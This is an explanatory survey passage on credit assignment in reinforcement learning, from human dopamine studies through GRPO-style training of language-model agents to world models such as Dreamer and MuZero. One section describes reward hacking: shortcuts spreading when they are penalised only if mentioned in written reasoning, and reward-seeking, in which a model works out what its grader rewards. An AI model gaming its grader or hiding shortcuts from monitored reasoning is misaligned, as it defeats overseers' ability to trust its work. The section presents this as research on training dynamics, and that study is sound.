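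Later experiments suggest that the inference affects other learning and depends partly on dopamine. When participants in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment* had to infer a hidden first outcome after seeing a second one, they gave the second less credit than when both were visible. In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021) found that dopamine strengthened the influence of the inference on model-free learning.

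People may also use a model after an outcome to work out what they should have done. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found signs of this in how participants rated the value of different options, but not in their choices. In the standard version of the task, choices look the same whether people use the model before they choose or after they see the reward.

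## Credit assignment when language models are trained by reward

Language models can also review an attempt once they know how it ended, and some recent training methods rely on this. The standard method is much cruder because it gives every word of an attempt the same credit.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which is called pre-training. They later use reinforcement learning to improve it on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In this stage, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now takes more computation than pre-training on balance. Lambert gives the example of a model called Beam,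 whose pre-training used 6,144 chips for under four weeks. Its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts.

The reward usually comes once, at the end. A single answer can take from 500 tokens for an easy problem to more than 30,000 for a hard one, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers. A model working as an agent also issues commands, such as a web search or a file edit, and reads the results. Each round of commands and results is a *turn*, and agent tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns.

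### One score for every token

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), introduced in 2024, is a policy gradient method without a critic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. The credit for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its score, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt in proportion to $\hat A_i$, with a limit on how much credit can change the policy in one update. The group's mean serves as the baseline.

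Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Attempt | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the problem into 340 + 68 and answers 408 | 1 | +1 |
| Splits it the same way, adds wrongly and answers 418 | 0 | −1 |
| Splits it into 340 + 78, corrects this to 68 and answers 408 | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses 400 | 0 | −1 |

The sound first step of the second attempt gets −1, and the mistake in the third gets +1. Averaging corrects some of these errors, as it does for blunders in won chess games. The model splits the problem in three attempts, which get +1, −1 and +1, so the average credit for that step is positive. But if all four attempts had failed, they would all have received zero credit, so the model learns nothing from a task it never solves.

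Averaging works less well on long tasks, where each step has a smaller effect on the result. By the two-standard-error rule, it takes about 50 attempts of each kind to detect a step that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and about 5,000 to detect one that raises it from 50% to 52%. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on turn 3 and then does dozens of things correctly. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter attempts.

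### Scoring the steps

A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores each intermediate step. In the multiplication example, it could give the split a high score and the faulty addition a low one. Training one usually takes many human judgements of individual steps, which are expensive and sometimes wrong. It is also often unclear what counts as a correct step. For example, no program can check whether opening a particular file was a good idea. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 propose ways to cope with this.

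In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that researchers now use step-level scores both to train agents and to evaluate them. They warn that if both sets of scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the evaluation will not reveal what went wrong in training.

A more direct approach is to restart the task from an intermediate point several times and count the successes. If 9 of 10 continuations from just before a step succeed and none from just after it do, the step lowered the chance of success by about 90 percentage points. Zhang proves that comparing an action with an alternative in this way gives the right answer on average, provided that each restart restores the same state and the rest of the procedure is the same. But running ten continuations from each turn of a 64-turn attempt takes about as many turns as 320 full attempts.

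Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, reduce this computation by cutting each attempt at only one point. They credit the opening, the part before the cut, for reaching a state from which the model often succeeds, and the part after the cut for doing better than other continuations from the same state. If half the openings lead to a state where 3 of 4 continuations succeed, and the other half to one where 1 of 4 does, the openings get credits of +0.25 and −0.25 respectively. The one success from the worse state gets +1, while each success from the better state gets +⅓, because success was already likely there. The method starts near the end of a known successful attempt and moves the starting point backwards as the model improves, so it needs such an attempt for each training task.

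GiGPO, a method from 2025, avoids restarts. It finds steps in different attempts that began from the same observation, and compares what happened afterward. If several attempts reach the same page of a web shop, for example, the method can compare the products they clicked on. But identical observations can follow different histories, as in the closed-bag umbrella problem, and a step can't be compared this way if no other step began from the same observation.

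*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which mixes GRPO's whole-attempt credit with GiGPO's step credit. The mix depends on how surprising the model's response was, judged by the probability the model gave it. A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and one at least twice as surprising gets all its credit that way. The rationale is that a surprising response suggests several actions were possible, so the choice among them is more likely to have mattered.

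GACA's experiments test this idea on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Whole-attempt credit alone gave a success rate of 85.9%, and step credit alone gave 84.6%. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and GACA reached 96.9%. When the experimenters shuffled GACA's mixing weights among the steps of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%, which is good evidence that it matters which steps get the finer credit. However, GACA's result comes from a single training run, so some of its roughly 4-point lead over the fixed mixture could be luck.

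### Hindsight from the model's own knowledge

The original hindsight method trained a classifier to work out which actions probably led to an outcome. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful ending to the model's prompt and computes how probable each action in the attempt now looks. If $p_t$ is this probability for the action at step $t$ (averaged over its tokens, so that long actions aren't penalised), the hindsight ratio is approximately

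$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} p_k},$$

within fixed limits. Steps with a higher ratio get more credit, on top of the credit from GRPO.

Tan and colleagues rely on the language model's "world knowledge" to pick out the actions that caused the result. A classifier trained from scratch would need many episodes to learn that putting an egg in a microwave heats it, but a language model has already been trained on text about microwaves. To the extent that its scores are right because it can predict what its actions do, it has a world model in the sense used here. It can produce these scores without simulating the intermediate states. The scores could also come partly from word association, because "microwave" often appears with "heat" whether or not the action worked. Both explanations are consistent with higher success rates after training.

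The original hindsight ratio divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome, but HCAPO divides by the average probability over the attempt, so a routine action can score well just because it is predictable. Suppose the policy takes an umbrella half the time, and knowing that the walk ended dry raises that probability to 0.9. The original ratio is then 1.8. If each routine step of the walk has only one sensible action, with a probability of 1, HCAPO gives the umbrella a ratio of about 0.9, which is lower than the ratio for the routine steps. If each routine step instead has two equally good options, the umbrella's ratio rises to about 1.8. The formula therefore works best when routine steps are less predictable than decisive ones. It also can't identify the step that ruined a failed attempt, because it multiplies the ratio by the final reward, which is zero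 when the attempt fails.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with HCAPO instead of GRPO raised its success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get a hindsight ratio without asking the model anything. They assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Bayes' rule then gives

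$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)},$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the chance of eventual success from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. If half the attempts that reach a kitchen succeed, but 80% of those that open the right cupboard do, opening it has a ratio of 1.6. GraphHCA uses the logarithm, a credit of +0.47. Since $\Phi$ is the policy's value function, hindsight credit becomes a measure of how much an action changed the expected outcome, much like a TD error.

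To estimate $\Phi$, GraphHCA merges the group's attempts into a graph of states and actions and passes their results back through it. A useful step in a failed attempt can therefore earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the state it led to. On ALFWorld, the method beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points and the best earlier step-level method by up to 4.7. The graph records where each action led, so it works as a small, temporary model of the environment, although Zhu and colleagues call the method model-free. GraphHCA assigns credit using this record instead of the language model's general knowledge.

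Self-Credit combines both kinds of evidence. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, train agents on searches so long that the model must periodically replace its history with a summary. Each summary cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and these citations are the model's proposal for where the credit should go. A model that received extra credit for every citation could simply cite everything, so the method checks the citations against other attempts at the same question:

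- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns get extra credit.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite them, the extra credit disappears.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite them, the penalty can increase.

On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests multi-step searches, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so chance could move a single score by about 5 points. Smaller gains on two other search benchmarks support this result. The method assumes that turns contribute independently to the result. Minsky thought this was true only of machines too simple to solve hard problems. For example, a search that finds a person's birthplace may be useful only if a later search looks up that town.

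Even a model with excellent general knowledge can't always assign credit from text alone. Suppose an agent installs a library with one command in half its runs and another in the rest, depending on a server setting that the logs omit, and every run succeeds. The first command might work on all servers while the second would have failed wherever the agent used the first, or the reverse might be true. The logs are identical in both cases, so a model couldn't tell from them which command was better. Zhang uses an example with this structure to prove that text histories don't always determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative.

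### Short tests and long tasks

The step-level methods look impressive beside GRPO, but it is harder to say which of them is best. These are the published success rates for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | None |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% | Matching identical observations |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | Another pass of the model over the attempts |
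| Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% | Several continuations from each cut |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% | Simple arithmetic, plus GiGPO's matching |

Without smoothing, HCAPO did no better overall than GiGPO, which uses no hindsight. The results also depend heavily on the setup. With newer training software and more past steps in the prompt, GiGPO reached 95.6% on ALFWorld, so a gap of nearly 5 points between two results could be unrelated to credit assignment.

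Most of these methods add little computation. GACA's arithmetic took 0.09 seconds of a training iteration of about 372 seconds. Zhu and colleagues measured about 10 seconds for HCAPO's extra pass, which would be under 3% of a 372-second iteration. Running continuations from intermediate points takes much more computation, because the model has to act in the environment again.

Task length is a bigger limitation. In GACA's experiments, ALFWorld tasks stopped after at most 50 steps and WebShop tasks after 15. In one set of software repair tasks that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and other agent tasks run past 100 turns. Matching states is also likely to be harder in software work, since two agents that edit the same files differently may never reach the same state again. Good results on ALFWorld are therefore weak evidence that GiGPO, GACA or GraphHCA would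 assign credit well over a long programming task. Self-Credit is better suited to long histories, but it still depends on finding similar turns in different attempts.

### Which habits share the credit

When credit covers whole attempts, training reinforces whatever the successful ones have in common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation inspired by population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $f$ of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of $\bar A$, one batch of GRPO training changes the behaviour's log-weight, which governs how often it occurs, by

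$$\Delta\theta = c \, f \, \bar A,$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training setup. Suppose a behaviour raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. If it occurs in half of all attempts, $f\bar A$ is 0.1. If it occurs in 1% of them, $f\bar A$ is about 0.004, so a rare habit spreads some 25 times more slowly at first, even though it helps just as much. Beam's developers fitted the constant on one run and compared the predictions with 318 training runs. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its later frequency more accurately.

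The equation does not require a behaviour to cause success, so a stock phrase that usually accompanies a good method will spread with it. Training can also discourage a method that often works. If a model solves 70% of its problems, a specialised method that works 60% of the time has a negative average advantage. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result, in which training can suppress correct strategies because they are less general.

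Credit can also go to the wrong part of an attempt. Suppose a shortcut scores 1, an honest solution scores 0.6 on average, and developers subtract 1 for shortcuts. If they penalize every shortcut, all shortcuts score 0 and honest solutions become more common. If they penalize only the shortcuts that the model mentions in its written reasoning, unmentioned shortcuts still score 1 and become more common instead.

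Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose training consists of 1,000 batches divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can receive credit in 100 batches, while a strategy that works in all of them can receive it in all 1,000. If the same batches are divided among 100 environments, the trick can receive credit in only 10, while the general strategy can still receive it in all 1,000.

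One such general strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to be. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

Variety also favours general skills, such as reading instructions carefully, so the prediction doesn't imply that reward-seeking will become dominant. The evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an increase in reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same increase in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

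## How a learned model of the environment assigns credit

A learner that can predict where each action leads can work out what the action contributes without averaging over many episodes. In the umbrella problem, one episode of each choice can be enough. Suppose the agent takes the umbrella, gets 6 points from the coin flips and ends dry, for a return of 7. It then leaves the umbrella behind, gets 10 points from the flips and ends wet, for a return of 9. A learner that compares these returns would conclude that taking the umbrella lowers the return by 2 points. But a learner whose model treats the flips as the same process in both episodes expects 8 points from them either way, the average of 6 and 10. It then values taking the umbrella at 8 + 1 = 9 and leaving it at 8 − 1 = 7, which gives the correct difference of 2 points in favor of taking it.

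This works only because the model pools what it learns about the flips. A model with a separate entry for each step with the umbrella and each step without it would predict returns of 7 and 9, because its predictions would be averages of what happened after each choice. So it would need as many episodes as simple averaging.

A model also helps when the rewards change. Suppose getting wet now earns a reward of +1 and staying dry earns −1. The learner's model already predicts that leaving the umbrella behind leads to getting wet, so the learner can use the new rewards to change its choice without any new trials. A learner that has only action values must repeat the walks to update them. Someone still has to supply the new rewards to the learner with a model, because an agent that always takes the umbrella never gets wet and so can't discover that the reward for it has changed.

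### What a model can leave out

A value function is the least that a learner can store about the future, because it doesn't record where the expected return comes from.

The *successor representation* stores how often the agent can expect to visit each later state under its current policy:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+k}=s') \,\Big|\, s_t=s\Big], \qquad v^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,s')\,r(s').$$

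Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $r(s')$ is the reward for being in $s'$. After taking the umbrella, the agent expects one visit to the dry ending and none to the wet one, so if the rewards change, it only has to recompute the sum.

But the expected visits depend on the policy. In Li and colleagues' task, suppose the agent has learned the right last action on the "skill" branch, and then the rewards for the two last actions swap. The successor representation is still based on the old last action, so it gives the skill branch a value of 0 and the "luck" branch a value of 0.5. The agent picks the luck branch, although it could earn 1 on the skill branch by switching its last action.

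A model that predicts the result of every action avoids this mistake, and it doesn't have to predict every detail of that result. A *value-equivalent* model only has to predict rewards and values correctly. The best-known example is the model in MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind. Such a model can treat red and blue umbrellas as the same, since both keep the agent dry. But if red umbrellas later earned a bonus, the model might be unable to distinguish them from blue ones.

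A *latent* model compresses what the agent has seen into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. The Dreamer agents work this way. A full predictor models the most detail, predicting the next observation itself, such as every pixel of the next video frame.

Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model can predict observations well and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing actions. The umbrella problem is an extreme case. Each episode has 101 bits of uncertainty, 100 from unpredictable coin flips and one from the ending. Learning what the umbrella does removes only one of those bits. A model that ignored the umbrella would therefore come within 1% of the best possible prediction score, but it would be useless for the only choice that matters.

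Models that reconstruct images have a similar problem. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) notes that reconstruction can draw an agent's model towards details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task, but adds that earlier versions of Dreamer-style agents that didn't reconstruct images consistently did worse on hard benchmarks. Rewards alone may give a model too little to learn from. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) raises this concern about MuZero and cites evidence that extra prediction targets let MuZero learn from less experience.

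### Practice in simulated experience

The simplest use of a model is to generate extra experience to learn from. In Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent updates both its values and its model after every real step. It then picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and updates its values as if that result had really happened.

In the ten-state chain, one-step TD learning took 97 episodes to raise the start state's value above 0.5. A Dyna agent needs only one real episode, because it can run through the ten transitions another 96 times in its model and get the same values. Dyna uses computation in place of experience. On a maze task in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps of experience to reach an optimal policy. Dyna needed only 62,000 but made almost six times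 as many updates.

An agent can get the same benefit on the chain without a model by using *experience replay*, which means storing the ten transitions and learning from them repeatedly. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that replay already does much of what people credit to models. If a model reproduces the observed transitions perfectly and the agent queries it only about those, the updates are identical to those from replay. An imperfect model used this way should probably do no better.

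Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games by comparing Rainbow, a Q-learning agent with replay, with SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the screen and trains its policy entirely inside that model. Rainbow had lost to SimPLe in an earlier comparison, but its settings there were meant for 500 times as much data. The researchers changed Rainbow to start learning from replayed experience sooner and do so more often, and to use 20 steps of real reward in each update instead of 3. With about 100,000 steps of experience per game, the adjusted Rainbow had a median score roughly 25% higher than SimPLe's and beat it on 17 games. It learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones.

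Simulated practice can also make learning unstable. Suppose a learner has a single weight $w$ and estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and of state 2 as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the right weight is 0. If the learner updates only state 1 and the model always predicts state 2 as the next state, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is $1.98w$. Each update therefore moves $w$ further from 0, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it becomes more than 10,000 times larger in 100 updates. In real episodes where state 2 leads back to state 1, each update at state 2 would shrink the weight about twice as much as an update at state 1 increases it. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes is stable for linear value estimates of this kind, and that replacing the stored next states with a model's predictions can remove this guarantee.

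### Passing gradients through the model

In simulated practice, the agent uses the model as a substitute environment and still learns by trial and error. If the model is a neural network, the agent can also use backpropagation to compute how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart described this approach in 1992. They trained a network to predict the results of actions, then held it fixed and passed the error in the result back through the network to the actions.

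Suppose the agent chooses the size of its umbrella, $u$, from 0 to 1. Its model predicts a wetness of $1-u$ and a final reward of 1 minus twice the wetness, which is $2u-1$. The gradient of the reward with respect to $u$ is 2, so the agent learns from one backward pass that a bigger umbrella is better. The coin flips don't affect the gradient, because nothing in the model connects them to the umbrella.

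Backpropagating through a learned model requires actions that can vary by small amounts. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, an agent can't decide "yes" slightly more, so the gradient of a yes-or-no choice is undefined. Long chains of steps are also a problem, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at each step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to almost nothing, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

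Combining a controller with a learned model goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Ha and Schmidhuber were the first to make training inside a compressed model work at scale on images, in 2018, and the Dreamer agents built on their design. Meulemans and colleagues describe Dreamer as passing policy gradients back through its model. The newest version, Dreamer 4, no longer does this. It simulates sequences of actions and estimates each action's advantage from predicted rewards and values (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, regardless of how large the advantages are. Dreamer 4 therefore assigns credit much as an actor-critic does, except that its experience comes from the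 model.

### Search before acting

An agent can also use its model at the moment of choice, by simulating several options and comparing them. MuZero and its successors do this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly extends the most promising sequences of actions. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes the four networks in one successor, EfficientZero V2:

- One turns the observation into a latent state.
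- One predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action.
- One estimates the value of a latent state.
- One proposes actions.

The search follows a sequence of actions for several steps, adds up the predicted rewards, uses the estimated value of the last state for any later rewards, and passes the total back to the first action. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that the results also serve as training targets, so the value network learns to match the values the search found, and the policy network learns to propose the actions the search rated highly. Later searches start from these improved estimates and proposals.

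Mistakes in the model do less lasting damage when an agent uses it only to search ahead than when it also learns values from simulated experience. If a Dyna agent's model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent learns a wrong value for a real place. An agent that only searches will walk to the supposed shortcut and collect the data that corrects the model. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this in a small grid of four rooms, with an agent that learned its values by ordinary Q-learning from real steps and used the model only to look ahead. Looking further ahead reduced the number of steps the agent needed to complete 100 episodes.

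*Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) applies the same division of labour to simulated robot arms. Its agent chooses actions by searching through imagined sequences, but learns its policy and values only from real transitions. On two sets of manipulation tasks, the agent learned from less experience than strong earlier methods and performed better.

### Working backwards

A *backward model* predicts which state and action came before a given state. When the agent learns something new about a state, it can immediately update the states that lead there, instead of waiting until it revisits them.

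Errors in a backward model are less harmful than errors in a forward model. Suppose a forward model wrongly predicts that a real square next to a wall leads straight to the goal. The agent then raises the value of that square and will walk into the wall. If a backward model wrongly predicts that a square inside the wall comes just before the goal, the agent raises the value of a place it can never visit. But a backward model can also wrongly predict a real square, and in a neural network a change to one state's value affects others. In the four-room grid, van Hasselt and colleagues found that backward planning learned faster than forward planning, with and without random movements. Replay did slightly better than the backward model later in training when movements weren't random.

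The late slowdown may come from the way a backward model depends on the policy. By Bayes' rule, it equals

$$\overleftarrow{P}_\pi(s,a\mid s')=\frac{d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{d_\pi(s')},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the agent visits $s$. If an agent that used to enter the kitchen from the hall starts coming in from the garden, then the right answer to "what came before the kitchen?" changes, even though the house is the same. A forward model doesn't have this problem.

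Whether forward or backward planning works better also depends on the shape of the environment. In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) built artificial environments with three layers of states. When the layers narrowed from 500 states to 50 to 5, backward planning estimated values more accurately, because new information about one late state applied to many earlier ones. When the layers widened from 5 states to 50 to 500, forward planning did better, because the value of an early state was an average over many possible futures and a backward update accounts for only one future at a time.

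### Why a model can need less data

Replay and a learned model start from the same data, so a model can improve on replay only by generalising to situations the agent has not seen. But value functions generalise too, and it isn't obvious why models should generalise better.

One advantage of a model is that it lets an agent use facts the environment reveals in states that have no value. Suppose the lock with a code of ten binary choices now has a screen that shows the correct code after every failed attempt. An agent that models the lock can read the code and open the lock by the second attempt. A learner that learns only values assigns no value to the screen, whatever it shows, so each failure rules out just one of the 1,024 codes. It needs about 500 attempts on average to find the right code, and about 500,000 with twenty choices.

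Wen Sun and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019. As Young and colleagues summarise it, Sun's group defined a model-free learner as one that has access to each state only through its possible optimal action values, and found families of environments in which a model-based learner needs exponentially less experience than any such learner. This definition is strict, because many people would also call an agent with a memory or an extra prediction task model-free, and such an agent might well learn to read the screen.

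Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht, also in 2019, found a smaller gap, but in a standard problem from control engineering, where the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. The model-based method needed less data by a factor that grew at least in proportion to the number of state variables. The reason may be that each observed step gives more equations about the model than about the value function. With ten variables, the value function has 55 coefficients, and each step gives one equation about them. The model has 100 coefficients for a fixed policy, but each step gives ten equations, one for each variable. Without noise, ten steps can be enough for the model, while the value function needs 55. The advantage disappears if the values are linear in the same features that the model predicts, because the two approaches then give the same answer.

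Young and colleagues prove a simpler theorem that applies directly to replay. Suppose a learner knows what kinds of environment are possible, and that these are deterministic with known rewards. It can keep every value function consistent with the observed transitions, or it can first discard every environment that contradicts them and then work out the values in those that remain. The second method never leaves more possible value functions than the first, and it sometimes leaves fewer. With the lock, one failed attempt leaves 1,023 by the first method and one by the second. If any action could lead anywhere, with no pattern to learn, both methods leave the same set.

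Neural networks don't come with a list of possible environments, so Young and colleagues also tested the idea in mazes of three by three squares. All learners had complete data on mazes with one inner wall, and varying amounts on two mazes with two walls. Success meant that most of 30 training runs chose the best move in every square of the two-wall mazes:

| Data on the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, 1 step at a time | Model, 10 steps at a time |
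|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest square | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model had learned from the one-wall mazes that walls block movement, and it could apply this to new layouts. The value network had only learned which moves were good in those mazes, which was misleading when a second wall blocked the usual route. Nobody had built the rule about walls into the model, so the result is good evidence for the intuition behind the theorem.

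The same held in larger tests where agents gathered their own data. In random mazes and in a grid with buttons to switch on, a simple learned model outperformed replay once the tasks became complex enough. In an open grid where every square had to be memorised separately, the model did worse than replay, and the gap grew as the grid got larger.

In a third task, the agent had to activate up to nine pipes in the right order, which random play manages about once in 387 million attempts. Agents using some of the learned models did better than an agent using a perfect model. The learned models wrongly predicted a partial reward when most of the pipes were active, which gave the agent something to work towards. A model-based agent can therefore also do well because of its model's mistakes, which makes it harder to judge the model from a high score.

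### When the model is wrong

Most mistakes do more harm. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and one error spoils everything after it, only 37% of 100-step simulations will be correct to the end. Many methods therefore keep their simulations short, which limits the damage but, as the mazes showed, also reveals less that the agent hasn't already seen.

Even a model's one-step predictions can be bad enough to stop learning. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) studied MBPO, a Dyna-style method that adds simulated steps to the training data of SAC, a standard actor-critic. On six simulated robots from the OpenAI Gym collection, MBPO learned faster than SAC and scored higher. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has similar robots, it did worse than SAC. On six of those tasks it never did better than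 random behaviour, although SAC learned them easily. Another Dyna-style method failed in the same way.

The simulations were one step long, so errors that build up over time can't explain the failure. Poor models may be part of the explanation. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured each prediction error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. In the six Gym tasks the error settled well below 25%, but in the tasks with a hopping robot it stayed above 100%, the error a model would have if it predicted zero for everything. Several repairs to the models and to other parts of the method did not consistently close the gap.

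This result is stronger evidence against one way of using models than against models in general. DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a latent model, had the best sample efficiency on the DeepMind Control Suite at the time.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Models are most valuable when an agent can't gather its own experience. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. Its developers first trained a model with 2 billion parameters to predict the video, then trained a policy to imitate the players, and finally let the policy practise inside the model. The goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

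Across 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning from recordings alone. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and language, imitated the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in Dreamer 4's learned model raised success rates compared with imitation alone, especially for the hardest items. This is good evidence that the policy learned something from simulated experience that it had not learned from the recordings.

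The result is weaker evidence about assigning credit over long delays. During the tests, the agent followed a fixed list of instructions from one intermediate goal to the next, and in training it was rewarded for reaching these goals. People had thus already divided the 20-minute problem into shorter ones, much as Minsky recommended. The agent's discount factor of 0.997 also removes most of the influence of rewards more than about 17 seconds away.

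The experiments also show that a model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. Kim notes that, without further assumptions, watching a world isn't enough to learn what would happen under different actions. Hafner and colleagues trained models on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. By one measure of image accuracy, these models achieved 85% of the improvement that came from including all the actions.

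Human players also tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's finished model, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14 of them. In the best earlier model they completed 5, partly because that model generated large structures after they had placed only a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

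### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of learning from little data is *Atari 100K*, the same set of 26 games on which Rainbow and SimPLe competed. Agents get 100,000 steps in each game, about two hours of play. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after the method it introduces, gives these results:

| Method | Use of predictions | Mean | Median |
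|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Practice inside the model | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| NASDAQ | Side-task | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| MR.Q | Side-task | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| SPR | Side-task | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Rainbow (improved) | None | 0.54 | 0.29 |

In a *side-task*, the agent learns to predict its future latent states but never uses these predictions to simulate experience or to search. The predictions only shape the internal features from which it estimates values. Researchers usually call such methods model-free, but they are not model-free under the definition used here, because they train a component to predict the next state.

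Dreamer leads on both measures, although a few games with very high scores account for much of the difference in means. Agents that search may do better. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports beating DreamerV3 by a large margin across several kinds of task with 50,000 to 200,000 steps, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2 the best agent on Atari 100K. The agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) used a single model for all 26 games and averaged 110% of the human score, close to the 114% of an earlier method that needed twice the storage.

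The strongest competing method that doesn't use simulation is BBF, a large Q-learning network also trained on a prediction task. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five such networks and averaged their value estimates. This raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about eight times the computation. Making a single network five times as wide lowered that average to 0.72. These figures can't be compared directly with the means and medians in the table, but by this measure a method that never simulates comes close to human level after two hours of play.

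Simulated practice still leads on Atari when agents have more data. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean score of 3.74 for DreamerV3 after 2.5 million steps. The paper's own method, which learns predictive features but doesn't simulate, scored 2.54, and Rainbow scored 1.08.

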